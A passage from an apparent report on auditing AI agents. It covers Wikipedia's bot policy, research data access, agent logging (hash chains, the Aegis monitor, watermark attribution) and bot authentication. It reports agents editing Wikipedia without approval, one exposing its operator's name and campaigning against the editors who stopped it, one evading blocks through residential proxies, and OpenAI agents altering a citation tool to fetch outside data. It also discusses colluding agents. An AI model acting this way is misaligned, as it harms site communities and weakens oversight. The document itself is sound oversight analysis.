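1. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, publishes a request. It states exactly what the bot will do and how fast, and links to discussions in which other editors supported the task.
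2. Anyone can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with technical experience, then usually allows a short trial.
3. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes. The bot has to run slowly enough for others to check them too.
4. The group approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs a new request.

An auditor can judge a bot's later actions against its request for approval. A bot approved to archive one project's discussions should not start archiving another's without asking, even if it does the work well. Because the proposal and approval for Addbot's mass removal of links were both on record, Geiger and Halfaker could tell that the removal was planned.

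Other rules establish who is responsible. A bot must have its own labelled account and identify its operator's account on its user page. The operator must repair any damage and answer complaints promptly, and should not reply from the bot's account. A bot that takes requests from other editors must verify who made each request and name that person publicly, typically in the edit summary. A similar rule on Moltbook would help show who was acting, because any post an operator had requested would carry a note of the request.

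The public edit history shows what a bot actually did, which matters when its edit summaries are wrong, as CyberBot II's were.

The policy also limits speed. Without explicit approval, a bot should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute. That still allows 1,200 an hour, far more than anyone is likely to read, so the limit mostly reduces the damage a faulty bot can do before somebody notices. Any administrator can then block the bot if it is running without approval or acting outside its approved task.

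Wikipedia's policy requires anyone who makes many careless edits at high speed to stop, whether the edits come from a bot, a person with a script or a person alone. Administrators therefore don't have to prove that an account is automated.

### What the system costs

Volunteers do nearly all of this work, and they don't always do it thoroughly. For example, other editors didn't discuss HagermanBot until it was already running. The "bot" label hides a bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, which saves patrollers time but means fewer people see the bot's mistakes. Operators don't have to publish their code, although the Bot Approvals Group can ask to see the code of bots with administrators' powers.

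Wikipedia can manage the system because it has few bots. Roughly 185,000 agents have posted or commented on Moltbook, and spending one hour on each would take about 90 people a full year.

LLM agents also fit the approval process badly. The policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as converting British spelling to American, because they would make too many mistakes. An operator can get an exception by showing that the bot will make no mistakes, or by persuading the community to accept a certain error rate. An operator would probably be unable to do either for an agent whose task is "improve articles about AI".

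### Access to data on Twitter

Twitter had no public register of its covert bots. Critics of a bot study often couldn't check the accounts it had analyzed, because few researchers shared their lists. Checking became harder after Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualified researchers use public data to study risks such as election interference. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

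This arrangement is weaker than Wikipedia's, because a researcher has to apply and a platform can resist. It also leaves out sites with fewer than 45 million users in the EU, and Moltbook probably has far fewer, even counting people who only read it.

### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist created several Wikipedia articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers, who check every new article, flagged the account on 6 March because its writing looked AI-generated. The account soon replied that it was an agent running on OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude, and it added a notice to its user page. According to ForkLog, the editor Chaotic Enby then blocked it as an unapproved bot.

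Wikipedia already had the rule it needed, but applying it depended on volunteers noticing the style of the agent's prose, because the agent hadn't labelled itself until they flagged its writing. Its editing speed may not have revealed that it was an agent either. The Wikipedian reports that it kept to a human pace, although the agent's own blog says it was "editing at scale". The timestamps in the account's public edit history would show how fast it edited.

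Several days after the block, Chaotic Enby asked the agent what its purpose had been. The agent could reply because a blocked account can normally still edit its own discussion page. It answered at length and gave the full name of a person it said was its operator. Another editor then posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding. An editor had used this method to stop the agent before the block, but this time it kept responding. Its public code history suggested that the operator had changed the program since then.

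The agent then wrote a complaint about the second editor. It objected to the word "clanker", a slur for robots, and called the string harassment. It also described questions about its operator as attacks on a private individual. Because it was blocked, it asked uninvolved editors to file the complaint for it. Wikipedia removed its access to the discussion page in response.

The operator's name was a problem because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' real identities, and nobody could be sure that the agent had given the right name. But the bot policy requires an operator's account, not a real name. The account can be under a pseudonym, as long as someone answers messages there and takes responsibility for repairs. The operator could have confirmed from that account that they ran the agent, so nobody would have had to rely on what the agent wrote. The rule against bots answering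 for themselves makes even more sense for agents that can write a fluent defence.

It is also unclear how much of the episode was the agent's doing. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's blog on the articles it wrote: "I chose them." But the operator told 404 Media that he had set the agent to add important things missing from Wikipedia. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that he also said he "might have suggested" it write about the experience. Wikipedia's records show every edit the agent made but not the operator's instructions, so they can't show whether the complaint was his idea too.

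Editors disagreed over whether the clause on "bot-like editing" already covered such agents. The clause applies to high-speed or large-scale editing, so it would not cover an agent that adds one plausible article a day. That agent would still break the rule against unapproved bots, which has no minimum speed, but editors would be much less likely to notice it.

On 19 March, editors reported a less cooperative account, HermeneuticMind, which was making LLM-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It was connecting through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It stopped replying, and Wikipedia blocked it. By then, a discussion of how to protect Wikipedia from AI agents had drawn more than 140 comments from over 36 people, a lot of volunteer time for two accounts that were fairly easy to catch.

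### A rule about text

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using LLMs to write or rewrite article content. The earlier guideline had banned only new articles that an LLM had written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use LLMs to suggest small improvements to their own writing and to help with translation.

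Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* gives the vote as 40 to 2, a total of 42, which is consistent with Adair's mention of a discussion among more than 40 editors. The rule was still in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

The rule makes suspicious articles easier to deal with, because editors no longer have to establish whether an agent or a person with a chatbot produced the text. But it doesn't give auditors a new record of who is running agents. It also doesn't apply when an agent changes a page's settings without writing prose, so the bot policy still has to cover those edits.

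### Agents that nobody had registered

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found activity on its wikis by agents it believed OpenAI was running. Nobody had requested approval for the activity. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), a few edits changed the configuration of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could fetch data from other websites through it.

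Almost all the other edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers don't see. English Wikipedia allows people to test a bot in a sandbox without approval if it makes very few edits, so some of these tests may have been within its rules, depending on how many edits each agent made and on which wiki.

The public edit history let outsiders check the edits afterwards. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, links to the foundation's published list of the edits, which anyone can compare with the page histories. Outside researchers could also examine edits on DseWiki, an old wiki for German software developers. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* reports that they documented 15,000 to 18,000 edits by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune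 (2026).

Edit histories don't record what agents read, so outsiders can't use them to see the millions of automated data requests that the agents on Wikimedia's sites also made. Those requests may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Even the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the servers, described attribution as difficult and said only that it "believed" the agents were OpenAI's.

### What an agent's own log should contain

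Wikipedia's system records what a bot does to Wikipedia. An auditor of LLM agents also needs to know what an agent read, which tools it used and who prompted it, and only the agent's own log can provide all of this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) sets out five requirements for such a log. The examples in the last column apply them to a Moltbook post.

| Requirement | Question | What the log would need |
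|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The full text the agent sent and the site's response |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Blocked attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every fact that the rules refer to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The operator, the agent, and any add-on or other agent involved |
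| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

The third requirement is that the log record the facts needed to test each rule. Suppose a forum makes agents mark any post that their operator asked for. If the log doesn't record whether a timer or a message from the operator started each turn, an auditor can't check compliance, even with a perfect record of the posts. Nian and colleagues call the verdict in such cases "undecidable", rather than "comply" or "violate". Whoever designs the log therefore needs to know beforehand which rules auditors will use it to test.

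Operators could also alter a log after an incident. One protection is a hash chain, in which each record includes a short code calculated from that record and the code before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Here *r*ₙ is the *n*th record, and H is a function that in practice never gives two different inputs the same code. If someone changes record 50, its code changes and no longer matches the one used in record 51. An operator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later code, so Nian and colleagues give their highest rating to records that also have a digital signature. The signature isn't enough if the operator holds the signing key. Sending the latest code to an outsider every day would solve this, because the operator couldn't change earlier records without contradicting a code the outsider already had.

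The log can still be incomplete. If an agent acts through a program that bypasses the logging software, the action will be missing even though the chain is intact.

Keeping such records probably doesn't have to slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe a system called Aegis that checks and logs each of an agent's tool calls before the call runs. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in one test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. The attacks were a curated set, so the result is weak evidence of how well Aegis would block new kinds of attack.

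Reading the records is far more expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. Few operators could afford a similar review, so auditors would need to choose in advance which events to check, or check a random sample.

When logs are missing, an auditor may still recover a little information from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe a method in which software slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that only someone with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, this identified which agent had produced each piece of text 82% to 87% of the time. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, accuracy fell to 22% to 24%. Random guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this second result may not be useful. However, the rival methods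 scored 4% at best, which suggests that the measure is stricter than a simple count of correct answers. The method also requires someone to add the pattern while the agent is writing, which an operator with something to hide would not do.

### Privacy and experiments

A full log raises a privacy problem, because the log of an agent that reads its operator's email will contain the email. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how people collect, keep and redact evidence, not as a requirement of auditability. Operators could respect that limit by keeping their logs private and publishing only the codes from the hash chain. In a dispute, an operator could reveal the relevant records, and an auditor could check that they matched the published codes.

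Researchers can avoid the problem by running their own agents. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE, software that logs everything a model receives and does during an experiment. TRACE is built on Pi, a program OpenClaw has also used to run its agents. Researchers can change one component at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the notes an agent carries forward, and repeat each run many times. They can also run the versions in random order, so an unannounced change to the model is less likely to affect only one of them.

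Hagar used it to test how notes about a user affect the sources that six models cite on the 2026 US midterm elections. All versions received the same search results. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points.

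These results show that one short sentence in an agent's notes can change its behaviour, so an agent can drift even if its model and instructions stay the same. An auditor who suspected that Moltbook posts were getting into agents' notes could use TRACE to test how such notes affect behaviour. But TRACE can't show which notes the real agents hold, so the auditor would still need their operators' logs.

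### How agents could identify themselves to websites

Website operators already ask automated visitors to identify themselves. Wikimedia, for example, has a policy on the "user agent", the line of text that names a program when it requests a page. But a program can put anything in that line, including the name of an ordinary web browser.

One proposed standard would have bots digitally sign their requests, with each signature linked to a domain name. A site could then be confident that a request came from a particular company, but it would not necessarily learn which of the company's agents sent it or on whose instructions. The standard would also be awkward for someone who runs an OpenClaw agent on a laptop and doesn't own a domain.

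Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, object that identifying every bot would make it easy for sites to discriminate between them. In their draft alternative, a site learns only that a bot belongs to an approved group:

1. The operator registers the bot with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that it meets certain conditions, such as belonging to a registered company.
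2. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement.
3. The bot proves to a site that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The proof includes a code that is always the same for that endorsement, site and period of time, so the bot can't use the endorsement twice to get extra access.
4. The site gives the bot a credential for a limited number of requests.

The site can't tell which bot made a request or link one bot's visits to each other. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that this makes the design unsuitable for auditing bots' behaviour or blocking particular bots. They also warn that an operator can obtain many credentials if registration is cheap.

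The design might still help on a forum, where an account name already connects an agent's posts. Moltbook could require a separate endorsement for every new account. Operators would remain anonymous, but opening 88 accounts would take 88 endorsements, and an anchor could refuse to issue that many to one person. Collusion between different operators would be no easier to detect, since they would still be anonymous.

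### Will operators register?

All these schemes depend on operators taking part, and even operators with nothing to hide may not bother. Libera.Chat, a chat network used mainly by free-software projects, effectively bans agents such as OpenClaw's through several general rules. Its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept connecting them anyway. Several wrote to the staff, apparently thinking the rules didn't apply to their software. Members favoured making LLM bots carry a machine-readable label but put off the decision, partly because they couldn't agree on whether to require it of all bots.

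Registration can be useful even if most colluders avoid it, as long as most honest operators comply. If 100 of 10,000 agents are colluding, and 90% of honest agents register but only 20% of colluders do, then 80 of the 1,070 unregistered agents are colluders. That is about 7.5%, compared with 1% of the whole population.

| | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 8,910 | 990 |
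| Colluding agents | 20 | 80 |

Colluders make up 1% of the whole population but 7.5% of the unregistered agents. The detector in the first base-rate example caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, so at a base rate of 1%, about 8% of its flags were correct. If the auditor ran it only on the unregistered agents, 42% of its flags would be correct, with 72 correct flags and 99 false ones. The auditor would miss the 20 colluders that had registered and would need another check for them.

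If only 20% of honest agents registered too, colluders would still be 1% of the unregistered group and the auditor would have gained nothing. So honest operators need a reason to register. On Wikipedia, the "bot" label lifts some of the software's technical limits, and bots without it are supposed to edit more slowly. Moltbook could similarly let registered agents post more often.
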